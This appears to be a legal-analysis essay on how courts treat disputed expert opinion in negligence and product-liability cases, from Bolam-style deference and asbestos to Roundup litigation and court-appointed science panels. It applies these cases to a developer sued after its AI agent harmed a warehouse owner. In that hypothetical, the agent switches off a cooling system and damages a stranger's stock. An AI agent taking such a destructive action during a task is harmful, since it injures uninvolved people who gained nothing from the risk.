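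| Court or judges | Breach by average employers | Breach by better-informed employers |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge and Supreme Court majority | January 1990 | January 1985 |
| Court of Appeal | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Supreme Court dissenters | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

Lord Mance, for the majority, relied on evidence that noise engineers and factory inspectors had all worked to the 90-decibel limit. Lord Dyson agreed, but said that following an official code is not always a defence, because the code may have been weakened by heavy lobbying, may cover a field in which everyone had grown apathetic, or may have fallen behind the science. He found none of these faults in the 1972 code, which an expert committee had prepared with care.

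Lord Kerr dissented because the code itself had warned employers that some workers would be at risk below the limit. By 1976 the employers could have estimated how many, and Inglis had found that the cost of voluntary ear protection was never a valid reason for not offering it. Kerr also criticised the engineers' evidence. One of them had agreed that he advised employers on how to comply with the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm.

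Kerr's conclusion follows more naturally from the balancing in *Stokes*, since the precaution was cheap and the damage permanent. The majority's decision is fairer to employers who had looked up the official limit and kept to it. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, writes that the decision effectively ended claims over noise of 85 to 90 decibels between 1978 and 1990, although the better-informed employers remained potentially liable from 1985. An AI developer could use the majority's reasoning if it had followed a careful official standard, but would have much more difficulty if it could show only that some researchers shared its view.

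The majority also disagreed about the better-informed employers. Mance thought Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had learned nothing new and were just more worried than others about published facts. In his view, Inglis had blamed them for "ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Dyson replied that they had concluded the limit was no longer acceptable, and that this made them liable if they did not act. Mance did not have a majority on this point, so Inglis's finding against them stood.

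This disagreement matters for AI companies with large safety teams. Mance accepted that an employer should do more if its own research produces relevant new knowledge, so both judges would expect a developer to act on a fault its staff had discovered in its model. They would probably disagree about a developer whose staff had only read the published papers and drawn more pessimistic conclusions than most. Dyson's approach could discourage companies from asking their researchers for candid opinions. But if a company had concluded that its product was unsafe, it would be odd to excuse it just because its competitors had not reached the same conclusion.

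### Computer malpractice and software contracts

American claimants have tried since the 1980s to hold software makers to a professional standard. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (Tobey, 2018) collects the few decisions in their favour. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana court thought commissioning a program was more like consulting a lawyer or doctor than buying "seed corn, soap, or cam shafts". In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court applied a professional standard to consultants who had advised on a computer system, because of their superior expertise.

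Most courts refused to follow *Diversified Graphics*. In *Superior Edge v. Monsanto* (2014), Monsanto complained that a software company had not delivered a working product on time. The federal court rejected Monsanto's professional negligence claim because Missouri generally limits such claims to state-licensed occupations. It distinguished *Diversified Graphics* because the consultants in that case had worked for an accounting firm, and accountants already had professional duties. Tobey thinks this misreads the decision, which had described the consultants' duties as those of computer experts. Other courts pointed out that programmers had no uniform training, no licences and no standards that the occupation had set for itself.

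Tobey expected these objections to weaken as software work became more like a profession and AI took over the work of doctors and lawyers. He cited a licensing exam for software engineers that Texas had announced in 2012. But the national body that set the exam withdrew it in 2019 because so few people took it. His stronger argument is that a licence should not be essential, because the second Restatement of Torts applies its rule about special skill to trades as well as professions, and mentions plumbers and blacksmiths.

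The claimants in these cases wanted courts to treat software makers as professionals because that could help the claimants get around restrictive contracts and the rule against claims for pure economic loss. The courts refused, which protected software companies from one kind of lawsuit but also left them without the deference that courts give doctors. If an AI agent damages a stranger's property, the developer can still face an ordinary negligence claim. Choi's proposal to treat AI developers more like doctors would have to overcome these decisions.

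English customers usually sue software suppliers for breach of contract. The Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 requires a business that provides a service to another business to use reasonable care and skill. In *BSkyB v EDS* (2010), the High Court found that an IT company had failed to do so, partly because it had not managed the project effectively. A judge can recognise poor project management without choosing between competing approaches to programming.

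A contract may also require more than reasonable care. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overcounted a council's local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low. The supplier argued that both sides had known the system was still in development. The Court of Appeal held that this did not entitle the supplier to provide software that could not do what was expected at that stage. If a customer sued an AI developer that had called its agent experimental, a court could reject that defence for the same reason. The warehouse owner has no such contract and would have to sue in negligence.

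### Do the reasons for deference fit an AI company?

Judges' lack of specialist training is as good a reason to defer to AI researchers as to surgeons, but only on technical questions. *J D Williams* suggests that a judge can decide without deference whether a company should have followed up an obvious warning. A company also cannot determine from expertise in machine learning how much risk it may impose on a warehouse owner to release a product sooner. The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction for doctors in *Montgomery*.

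Some bad outcomes are also unavoidable in certain professions. A patient may die despite excellent care, so a death is weak evidence of negligence. The warehouse owner's stock, unlike a sick patient, was not already in danger. Gregson says courts excuse some errors because even a reasonable person is fallible. Several of his examples involve people with almost no time to think, such as a police driver who skidded into a suspect during a chase. A developer, however, may have weeks to study its test results and can postpone the release. Some faults will escape even careful testing, but the ordinary negligence standard already allows for that.

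Training and discipline give courts some assurance that a profession's accepted practice is more than a convenient habit. AI researchers, unlike doctors, are not licensed. American courts have treated the lack of licensing as a reason to refuse software makers professional status. English courts are less strict, since the council in *Adams* could rely on *Bolam* without any professional qualifications. The lack of professional discipline is still a good reason to be more sceptical of AI companies' accepted practices, especially those that save them money.

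Finally, a patient chooses a surgeon, can ask questions and hopes to benefit from the operation. In English law the *Bolam* test does not require this, since neither the children in *Adams* nor the schoolchildren under the tree had chosen anything. But the locks in *Adams* also protected the same family from burglars and falls, whereas the AI agent offered the warehouse owner nothing in return for the risk. The owner is more like the Dunlop workers who developed cancer from Nonox S, a chemical that ICI had sold to their employer. legalguide.ie's *Guarantees* quotes the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Wright v Dunlop* (1973) that ICI owed them a duty to take "all reasonable steps" to satisfy itself that the chemical posed no substantial risk of substantial injury to their health.

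## Manufacturers sued over disputed science, from asbestos to glyphosate

In the asbestos cases, American courts worked out what manufacturers must know about their products. Clarence Borel fitted asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and a cancer called mesothelioma, and died before his claim came to trial. The manufacturers argued that until the 1960s nobody could have known that the dust endangered insulation workers as well as people in asbestos factories.

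In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict against manufacturers of asbestos insulation. Judge Wisdom held that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert" in its product. It must keep up with scientific discoveries and run its own tests. None of the companies had tested how their products affected insulation workers.

They did have one reassuring study, a survey published in 1946 of 1,074 men who covered pipes in naval shipyards. It found three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But about 95 per cent of the men had done it for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer than that to appear. An expert would have seen that the survey could not have detected most of the harm. The same criticism applies to an AI developer that relies on a short evaluation to rule out a fault that develops slowly.

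The rule works well when experts agree, but when they disagree, somebody has to decide which expert's view the manufacturer should be held to. In Schachtman Law's *Two Schools of Thought for Warning Standards*, the defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman complains that the law offers little help with this. A court could ask what most experts believed when the company sold the product, which favours the company, or whether any serious expert had already given a warning, which favours the claimant.

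### Known, knowable and reasonable

A manufacturer's liability depends partly on the kind of claim. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and the lack of a warning can make a product defective. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an electrician who had worked at a naval shipyard from 1941 to 1976 blamed asbestos for his lung disease. The California Supreme Court had to decide whether the manufacturers could argue that nobody had known of the danger at the time.

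It held that they could. A manufacturer is strictly liable only for failing to warn of a risk that was known or knowable in light of the "generally recognized and prevailing best scientific and medical knowledge" of the day. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that omitting the warning was unreasonable. In negligence, the claimant must prove that a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have known of the risk and warned of it.

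The court illustrated the difference between negligence and strict liability with a company whose own tests contradict those of other scientists. Such a company might reasonably decide that no warning is necessary and so escape liability in negligence, but the reasonableness of that decision is no defense under strict liability. An AI developer sued in negligence could quote this passage if its own tests were good enough to justify disagreeing with other scientists.

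The same court applied *Anderson* to prescription drugs in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), a claim by a patient who had taken the sleeping pill Halcion. The manufacturer, Upjohn, feared having to warn of every side effect anyone had ever suspected. The court replied that companies need not warn of speculative risks. It added that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions could be evidence of whether a risk was knowable, but would not settle the question.

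"Generally recognized" and "prevailing" suggest a majority view, while "best" suggests quality, so *Anderson* left room for argument about minority science. European law came closer to settling whether it counts. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows a European directive, a manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time would not have enabled a producer to discover the defect. In a 1997 case about that defence, Advocate General Tesauro, an adviser to the European Court of Justice, said that even one isolated warning could make a risk foreseeable. He made an exception for research that manufacturers could not realistically have found, such as a paper published only in Chinese in a regional Manchurian journal. The court agreed that the most advanced knowledge counts if it was accessible. A single expert might therefore defeat a manufacturer's defence, even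 though a small group of experts can clear an English doctor under *Bolam*.

### A vaccine and a spermicide

Disputed science also makes it hard to prove that a product caused an injury. In *Loveday v Renton* (1988), a girl's family blamed her brain damage on whooping-cough vaccine. The English High Court first had to decide whether the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage in young children. A large British study had estimated that it did so about once in 310,000 injections. After months of expert evidence, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith examined the individual cases behind that estimate and found other likely explanations for the children's illnesses. He had started out thinking that the vaccine could cause the damage but ended up unpersuaded, though he accepted that it was possible and that nobody could prove otherwise. The claim failed on causation, so he never had to decide whether anyone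 had been careless.

An American family won in *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), although its science was no stronger. A girl was born with a deformed hand and most of one arm missing after her mother used a spermicide around the time of conception. Some studies had suggested a link with birth defects and others had not. A federal judge sitting without a jury believed the family's experts, partly because of how they came across as witnesses, and awarded $5.1 million. An appeals court upheld most of the award and said the family did not have to wait for doctors to settle the question. Later studies did not confirm the link. The company was liable because it had given no warning, but the main dispute was about causation, which the judge decided by choosing which experts to believe.

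Claimants do better when they can identify a specific failure in testing. In *Best v Wellcome* (1992), the Irish Supreme Court held a manufacturer liable for a boy's brain damage after he received the same kind of vaccine as in *Loveday*. The manufacturer had clearly breached its duty of care by releasing an unusually potent batch that had failed one of the company's own tests, and the court accepted the mother's evidence that his convulsions began soon after the injection.

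A 20 per cent chance that a danger is real may justify a cheap precaution, but it is not enough to prove causation. The warehouse owner would find causation easier to prove than the parents in *Loveday*, because the agent's records would probably show it switching off the cooling system. With a disputed chemical or drug, the same scientific uncertainty affects both breach and causation, whereas with an AI agent it may affect mainly breach.

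### What scientists disagree about

Monsanto began selling the weedkiller Roundup in 1974. Its active ingredient, glyphosate, blocks an enzyme that plants need and animals do not have. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in people, mainly non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, another kind of damage to cells.

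The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagrees. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the agency classified glyphosate as unlikely to cause cancer in 1991 and reaffirmed that view when it reviewed the chemical again after IARC's finding. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA.

The two agencies were partly answering different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, while the EPA asks whether it is likely to at the levels people encounter. IARC used published research, and the EPA also used many unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. IARC gave more weight than the EPA did to tests of complete products such as Roundup, which contain chemicals besides glyphosate.

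Studies of glyphosate and cancer in people have produced conflicting results. A 2018 analysis of more than 54,000 American pesticide users, most of whom had used glyphosate, found no overall link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A 2019 analysis that combined this study with others found that the most heavily exposed people had a 41 per cent higher risk of the disease than other people.

Even the higher figure, a 41 per cent increase in risk, would not by itself show that glyphosate probably caused a particular claimant's cancer. If 100 people in an unexposed group would develop the cancer, 141 would develop it in a similar group of heavy users, and 41 of those cases would be due to glyphosate. The chance that glyphosate caused any one user's cancer would then be 41 in 141, or about 29 per cent, and a claimant has to show a chance above 50 per cent. To win, claimants need experts to explain why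 glyphosate is the more likely cause in their own case, for example because the claimant used unusually large amounts and had no other known risk factors. A 41 per cent increase could still be a good reason for a warning, since it would mean many extra cancers among millions of users.

The EPA's position has also weakened. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the agency's 2020 conclusion, partly because the agency had not followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer risks. In November 2026 researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published three reviews of the existing research. Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from an environmental group that has long criticised the EPA, reports that the researchers found strong evidence of cancer in animals. The results in people were less consistent but included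 links with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The researchers reviewed much the same studies as the EPA, so the dispute is largely about how to weigh the evidence. On 5 December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) described scientists as still divided.

### *Johnson* and *Hardeman*

Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper in California, sprayed a Monsanto glyphosate product at work and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In 2018 a jury awarded him $289 million, including $250 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Edwin Hardeman, also of California, used Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller Roundup on his land until 2012 and learned in 2015 that he had the same disease. In 2019 a federal jury awarded him about $5.3 million in compensation and $75 million in punitive damages. Hardeman's jury had to decide whether Roundup caused his cancer before it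 heard most of the evidence about Monsanto's conduct.

Both juries found Monsanto negligent as well as strictly liable. Both appeals courts rejected Monsanto's argument that the risk had not been knowable because the prevailing scientific view was that glyphosate did not cause cancer. In *Johnson v. Monsanto* (2020), the California Court of Appeal held that the jury could find a risk knowable even though Monsanto described the evidence for it as a minority view. In *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021), the federal appeals court held that several studies published before 2012 were enough to show that the risk was knowable, although IARC did not issue its finding until three years after Hardeman stopped using Roundup.

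These decisions left the jury to weigh minority science against the regulators' view, and other juries found for Monsanto on similar evidence. This gives a manufacturer much less protection than the *Bolam* test gives a doctor. Under *Bolam*, the regulators' support would almost certainly have defeated the claims.

Punitive damages depended more on how Monsanto had treated the scientific question than on the answer. The jurors in *Johnson* heard that James Parry, a toxicologist hired by Monsanto, had raised concerns about damage to DNA in 1999, and that the company carried out only some of the further tests he recommended. The Court of Appeal thought the jury could infer from evidence like this that Monsanto cared more about defending its product than about public health. It upheld punitive damages but reduced Johnson's total award to $20.5 million. In *Hardeman*, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria,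 also thought Monsanto deserved punishment for trying to suppress questions about safety. But nobody had shown that it concealed a danger it knew to be real, and he cut the punitive damages from $75 million to $20 million. The appeals court upheld that figure.

### The Supreme Court's decision in *Durnell*

A Missouri jury awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about twenty years, because the label did not warn him about cancer. Monsanto objected that federal law did not allow it to add the warning. In its brief to the US Supreme Court, Monsanto (2026) complained that such claims let state juries consider the same evidence as the EPA and reach different conclusions.

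The Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two on 25 June 2026. Federal law prohibits states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and that Monsanto had to use that label until the agency changed it. A state claim based on the missing warning would therefore impose a different requirement. *Carson v. Monsanto* (2020) records that the EPA had already said it would refuse to approve labels with California's cancer warning, which it considered false and misleading.

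Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She thought Missouri was enforcing the same requirement as federal law, which prohibits the sale of pesticides without necessary warnings. She also objected that the decision left Durnell without a remedy for the harm he suffered. Her argument is especially strong when an agency's review is out of date, though Kavanaugh replied that anyone may ask the EPA to reconsider and challenge its answer in court.

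The majority held that a state may not penalise a company for using a label that federal law required. This defence is much narrower than reliance on a regulator's opinion, and the majority did not decide that the EPA was right about glyphosate or that Monsanto had acted carefully. Where no such statute applies, a regulator's view is normally only evidence of reasonable care, as it was in *Carlin*. An AI developer could use the reasoning in *Durnell* only if Congress had displaced the relevant state claims and federal law had required what the developer did.

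### The claims that remain

The first trial to follow *Durnell* opened in St Louis in September 2026. Theresa Aretino, Cynthia Fernandez and Betty Larkin, who developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after using Roundup, argued that it was defectively designed and that Monsanto had been negligent to sell it. According to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026), their lawyer told the jury that Monsanto had never done all the necessary testing and that the EPA's review was outdated. The lawyer for Bayer, which has owned Monsanto since 2018, relied on decades of safety reviews by regulators around the world.

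The jury unanimously found for Monsanto on 29 October (Knauth, 2026, *Bayer wins Roundup weedkiller cancer trial while awaiting settlement ruling*). The verdict does not show whether the women lost on breach or causation. Bayer says that *Durnell* rules out design and negligence claims too, but the claimants' lawyers disagree. These claims can be hard to separate from warning claims. The *Hardeman Pretrial Order* (2019) noted that the jury might have considered Roundup's design defective simply because the product came without a warning.

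*Durnell* also stopped claimants from arguing that the company should have added a warning, which was the easiest precaution to defend as reasonable because adding a sentence to a label costs little. They have to argue instead that the company should have tested more, changed the product or stopped selling it. Extra testing helps only if it would have revealed the danger, and changing the product is difficult if glyphosate itself is the problem. In its *Motion for Judgment Notwithstanding the Verdict* (2025), filed in another Roundup case, Monsanto argued that blaming glyphosate's inherent chemistry did not establish a defect in Roundup's design.

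Claimants can reply that Bayer has already replaced glyphosate in its American products for home gardeners. *Bayer won its Roundup case* (Savage, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did so "exclusively to manage litigation risk". The replacement shows that a change was possible for gardeners, but not that farmers had an equally good alternative or that the new products are safer.

A California case could open another route to liability. Patients who took a Gilead HIV drug say the company negligently delayed a safer one, without claiming that the drug they took was defective. The case was still before the state's Supreme Court in July 2026, according to Jarrell (2026) in *After Durnell, California's Roundup litigation model faces a federal reckoning*. If the patients win, people injured by an AI model might argue that its developer negligently held back a safer version.

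Most of the Roundup claims will probably never reach a jury, because on 20 November a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports average payments from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used the product, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. The settlement also covers users who become ill in future. Objectors could still appeal, and Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer.

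The EPA is reviewing glyphosate again. It had expected to finish by the end of 2026, but Neeley (2026) reports in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that the agency will now consider more evidence and finish early in 2027. A new conclusion could affect future labels, but it could not by itself show what a reasonable manufacturer should have known decades earlier.

### Should manufacturers have a two-schools defence?

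In *Two Schools of Thought*, Schachtman argues that cases like *Johnson* treat manufacturers unfairly. He describes lawyers searching old medical literature for a writer who said the product was dangerous. The company then cites other writers who disagreed, but the jury knows about the claimant's illness and judges the old dispute with hindsight. He proposes giving manufacturers the defence that Pennsylvania gave doctors in *Jones v. Chidester*. If respectable experts doubted the danger at the time, the company would have a complete defence to a failure-to-warn claim and could not be ordered to pay punitive damages.

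He is right about hindsight. Mr Justice Mustill gave a similar warning in the shipyard case, and *Wells* shows that a judge can choose the side that later research does not support. It is also odd to call a company careless for believing what most of the world's regulators believe.

But the defence does not fit most product cases. Doctors in Pennsylvania cannot use it for a disputed diagnosis, and deciding whether a chemical causes cancer is more like making a diagnosis than choosing a treatment. Schachtman also switches between a "respectable minority" and a "considerable number" of experts, although the difference decided *Brannan v. Lankenau Hospital*. In his other article, he suggests that counting experts may be a lazy way to avoid examining the evidence. That is a good criticism of *Jones* and a reason not to extend the decision to manufacturers.

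A manufacturer can also influence how long the scientific question stays open. Doctors in cases like *Jones* do not control the research on their methods, but a manufacturer often has the money, the data and the product needed to investigate. If the support of sceptical experts were a complete defence, a manufacturer would have less reason to run a test that might prove them wrong. The duty to test in *Borel* removes this advantage of not testing. A company has a good defence to a negligence claim if it has investigated thoroughly and still agrees with the sceptics, but not if it ignored advice to do more tests.

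The cost of a warning matters too. A company can tell customers that scientists disagree, without conceding that the critics are right, and let them decide whether to wear gloves or buy something else. Schachtman's proposal would excuse the company for not doing so even if a warning would have cost almost nothing.

However, warnings can do harm. In the 1970s, publicity linking the whooping-cough vaccine to brain damage frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. Vaccination rates fell from nearly 80 per cent to about 30 per cent, and large epidemics followed. Inaccurate warnings can also mislead people. In 2023, a federal appeals court held that California could not force companies to print its standard cancer warning for glyphosate, because the message was too controversial. These are good reasons to let a court consider what a particular warning would have done. A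 complete defence would prevent that. In the AI case, a warning would have been of little use because the warehouse owner would never have seen it.

The most serious danger is that a company may pay for the school of thought that protects it. In 2000 three outside scientists published a review that found no health risk from Roundup, and regulators cited it for years. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review, but internal emails that emerged in the litigation suggested that its employees had written parts of it. The journal retracted it in late 2025, partly for that reason. A court that merely counted respected names would have counted those three scientists in Monsanto's favour. AI companies employ or fund many of the people who study alignment, so a court would need to know who paid for the research, who chose what to publish and whether independent researchers could repeat the work.

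Schachtman's argument is strongest on punitive damages. A company that honestly sides with competent sceptics may be negligent, but it rarely deserves punishment. Chhabria took the lack of a concealed danger into account when he reduced Hardeman's award. But a complete ban on punitive damages in such disputes would go too far, because a company can suppress unfavourable results while scientists are still arguing about what they mean.

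## How courts settle disputes between expert witnesses, 1993 to 2026

Courts sometimes choose between experts by how they come across as witnesses, as the judge in *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* partly did. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check the method behind an expert's opinion before a jury hears it. English judges exclude fewer experts, but they require those who give evidence to explain where they disagree and why.

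### From *Frye* to *Daubert*

For most of the twentieth century, American courts commonly used a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to call a psychologist who claimed to detect lies by measuring blood pressure. The appeals court ruled the testimony inadmissible because the technique had not gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under the *Frye* test, judges don't have to understand the method themselves. But the test excludes sound new methods until most of the field accepts them, and it admits any bad method that the field has accepted.

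The families in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies of over 130,000 patients and said none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on laboratory and animal research and on their own unpublished reanalysis of the human studies. The lower courts excluded these experts' testimony because their approach was not generally accepted.

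The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced *Frye*. FindLaw's *Assisting the Court* summarises the decision as requiring judges to consider whether a theory can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and how widely the field accepts it. But the families lost again when the case returned to the appeals court in 1995. That court cared whether experts had done their research before being hired to testify, and none of the families' experts had.

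In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's duty to check that expert testimony is reliable to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert blamed a defect unless he found at least two of four signs that the owner had misused the tyre. The court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony because nothing showed that other experts used this method. It said judges may adapt the *Daubert* factors, but an expert must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in ordinary professional work.

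That flexibility would help both sides in the warehouse case. A researcher who says that alignment training fails in untested situations can usually describe experiments that others could repeat. Nobody is likely to know the error rate, because laboratory failures do not show how often customers will encounter them. The researcher would also have to connect those experiments to this developer's agent. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

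### The 2023 amendment and what it leaves to the jury

Some judges kept treating weaknesses in an expert's reasoning as questions for the jury. The committee that revised Federal Rule of Evidence 702 in December 2023 thought this was often a mistake, according to Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony*. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that the change took six years of work. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) now requires the side calling an expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and reliably applies them to the case.

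The developer's experts have to meet this standard too. If an expert testifies that most competent researchers would have released the agent, a federal judge could ask how the expert knows. A survey or a set of published release decisions would be a much better answer than the personal impressions that were enough in *Gala v. Hamilton*.

Two experts who contradict each other can both testify under Rule 702, which does not require an expert to be right. The notes to the 2000 version of the rule say that it allows testimony based on "competing principles or methods in the same field of expertise". Once both experts are admitted, the judge normally cannot dismiss the claim just because one seems more convincing, and the jury has to choose between them. The trial judge in the federal glyphosate litigation let the claimants' experts testify although he found the evidence equivocal.

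Exclusion matters more to claimants, because a claimant whose only expert on causation is excluded usually loses before trial. State courts may apply a different test from federal ones. Pennsylvania and New York, for example, still use versions of *Frye*, which could make it harder for either side to introduce a new way of testing AI models.

### The breast implant panel

American judges can also appoint their own experts. *Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge divide the cost between the parties and decide whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert. The parties may still call their own witnesses. In his concurrence in *Joiner*, Justice Breyer strongly encouraged judges to use this power, as the blog post *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts* notes. Judges have seldom done so. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency,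 once conducted a study because a member of its board had asked why such appointments were so rare.

The best-known court appointments of experts came in the litigation over silicone gel breast implants. Thousands of women claimed that silicone had caused lupus and other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, and about 27,000 cases went to Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama for pretrial work. In 1996 he appointed four scientists: Betty Diamond, an immunologist; Barbara Hulka, an epidemiologist; Nancy Kerkvliet, a toxicologist; and Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, *Neutral Science Panels*, 2001).

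Pointer asked the neutral experts whether existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants caused or worsened these diseases. He also asked whether others in their professions would regard a contrary opinion as "legitimate and responsible disagreement". The second question is close to the *Bolam* test. A judge in an AI case could ask it of neutral experts instead of relying on the defendant's witnesses to prove that a responsible body of opinion exists.

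The panel reported in November 1998. Hulka found no association between implants and any connective tissue disease. Kerkvliet concluded that most of the animal evidence showed no effect on autoimmune disease. Diamond and Tugwell criticised the quality of many studies, and neither found a distinctive illness caused by silicone. A 1999 Institute of Medicine review reached conclusions consistent with the panel's.

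The report changed the litigation, although it was not binding. Pointer told Hooper and colleagues that claims for these diseases had dropped out of settlement negotiations, which lowered the amounts women received. Other judges cited the report when they excluded claimants' experts. One federal judge kept the panel's findings from the jury, which reached the opposite conclusion. The judge then overturned the jury's $10 million verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

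All this took about three years. The panel cost nearly $1 million, plus more than $1 million for its members' lawyers. Judge Robert Jones in Oregon got advice from four scientists on a smaller group of cases in about four months, for $76,000, and made the decisions himself. His epidemiologist generally thought the claimants' epidemiologists had reasoned soundly, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

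Finding neutral experts was one of the hardest parts. Pointer's selection committee spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months, and all four who served had refused at least once. Many candidates, especially toxicologists, had worked for the manufacturers. One candidate said by phone that he had no conflict, but then revealed that a defendant had recently paid him a five-figure sum to testify, and declined to sign the form.

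A dispute arose despite this screening. The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* reported that the women's lawyers accused Tugwell of failing to disclose contacts with Bristol-Myers Squibb, a defendant. The company said the contacts were minimal, proper and unrelated to implants. Pointer found Tugwell's work objective and blamed ambiguous instructions for the lack of disclosure, but he let the lawyers question Tugwell about it at length.

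The committee also excluded anyone who had studied implants, since they might already have taken a side. It could still find qualified members, because an epidemiologist who had worked on breast cancer could learn the implant literature. In a field as small as AI alignment, the same rule might exclude nearly everyone able to judge the evidence. A better panel would include researchers from both camps who disclose their funding, and statisticians or software safety engineers with no stake in the dispute.

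### The C8 panel

Pointer told his scientists not to do their own research, so they could not have helped much if few studies had existed. The C8 Science Panel could do research to fill gaps in the evidence. From the 1950s, a DuPont plant in West Virginia released C8, a chemical used to make Teflon. The C8 contaminated drinking water, and residents sued. Under a settlement approved in 2005, the two sides jointly chose three independent epidemiologists for the panel and agreed in advance what would follow from their findings (*Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co*, Sixth Circuit, 2022).

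For each disease, the panel had to decide whether a link with C8 among the residents was more likely than not. If it found a probable link, DuPont could not dispute that C8 can cause the disease (general causation), but could still dispute that C8 had caused it in a particular person (specific causation). If it found no probable link, residents with that disease could never sue DuPont over it, even if later research proved them right.

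More than 69,000 people provided blood samples and medical records, partly because the residents had voted to make their own settlement payments depend on a medical examination. The litigation stopped for about seven years while the panel worked. By 2012 it had found probable links with six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, and none with about fifty others.

One of the six was ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. Nobody had previously studied whether C8 was linked to autoimmune diseases in people, according to the C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012). The panel divided people into four groups by exposure and found that the risk of colitis was 1.89 times as high in the second group as in the lowest, 2.58 times as high in the third and 3.18 times as high in the highest. When the panel counted only the 30 cases that arose after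 the residents' first blood tests, the risk still rose with exposure, but chance could have explained the pattern. The panel found a probable link based only on its own study.

If those figures reflect cause and effect, C8 caused about 69 per cent of the colitis cases in the highest group (2.18 divided by 3.18) but only 47 per cent in the second. The settlement let people in both groups sue, although someone in the second could not have shown from the statistics alone that C8 probably caused their colitis.

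It also limited DuPont's arguments about individual claimants. Travis Abbott, who had testicular cancer twice, sued in 2017. The trial judge did not let DuPont argue that Abbott's exposure had been too low to cause the cancer, though DuPont's experts could suggest other causes. The jury awarded him $40 million, and the appeals court upheld the award. The panel had not considered whether DuPont was careless, but three earlier juries had found that it was, and the trial judge did not let DuPont contest the point again.

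An AI developer and the people its model had harmed could make a similar agreement. Independent researchers would get the model, its training records and enough computing power to find out how often it failed in the disputed way. This would be especially valuable because developers hold most of the evidence in this field, but it would require the developer's consent. Nobody would want to wait seven years, but reproducing a failure in a preserved copy of a model may take only weeks, unlike studying an epidemic of diseases that develop slowly.

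### Part 35 in England

English courts have regulated expert evidence in civil cases through Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules since 1999. A party needs permission to use an expert. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever is paying them. If there is a range of opinion, the expert's report must summarise it and explain the expert's own position. An expert who supports a developer therefore cannot leave out the views of researchers who think the developer's tests are inadequate.

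The court can order opposing experts to discuss the case and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. The statement binds the parties only if they agree to be bound, but a point both experts accept can badly damage a party's case, as it did the doctor's in *Hodgson v Hammond*. In an AI case, experts who disagreed about whether a release was reasonable might still agree on which situations the tests had covered.

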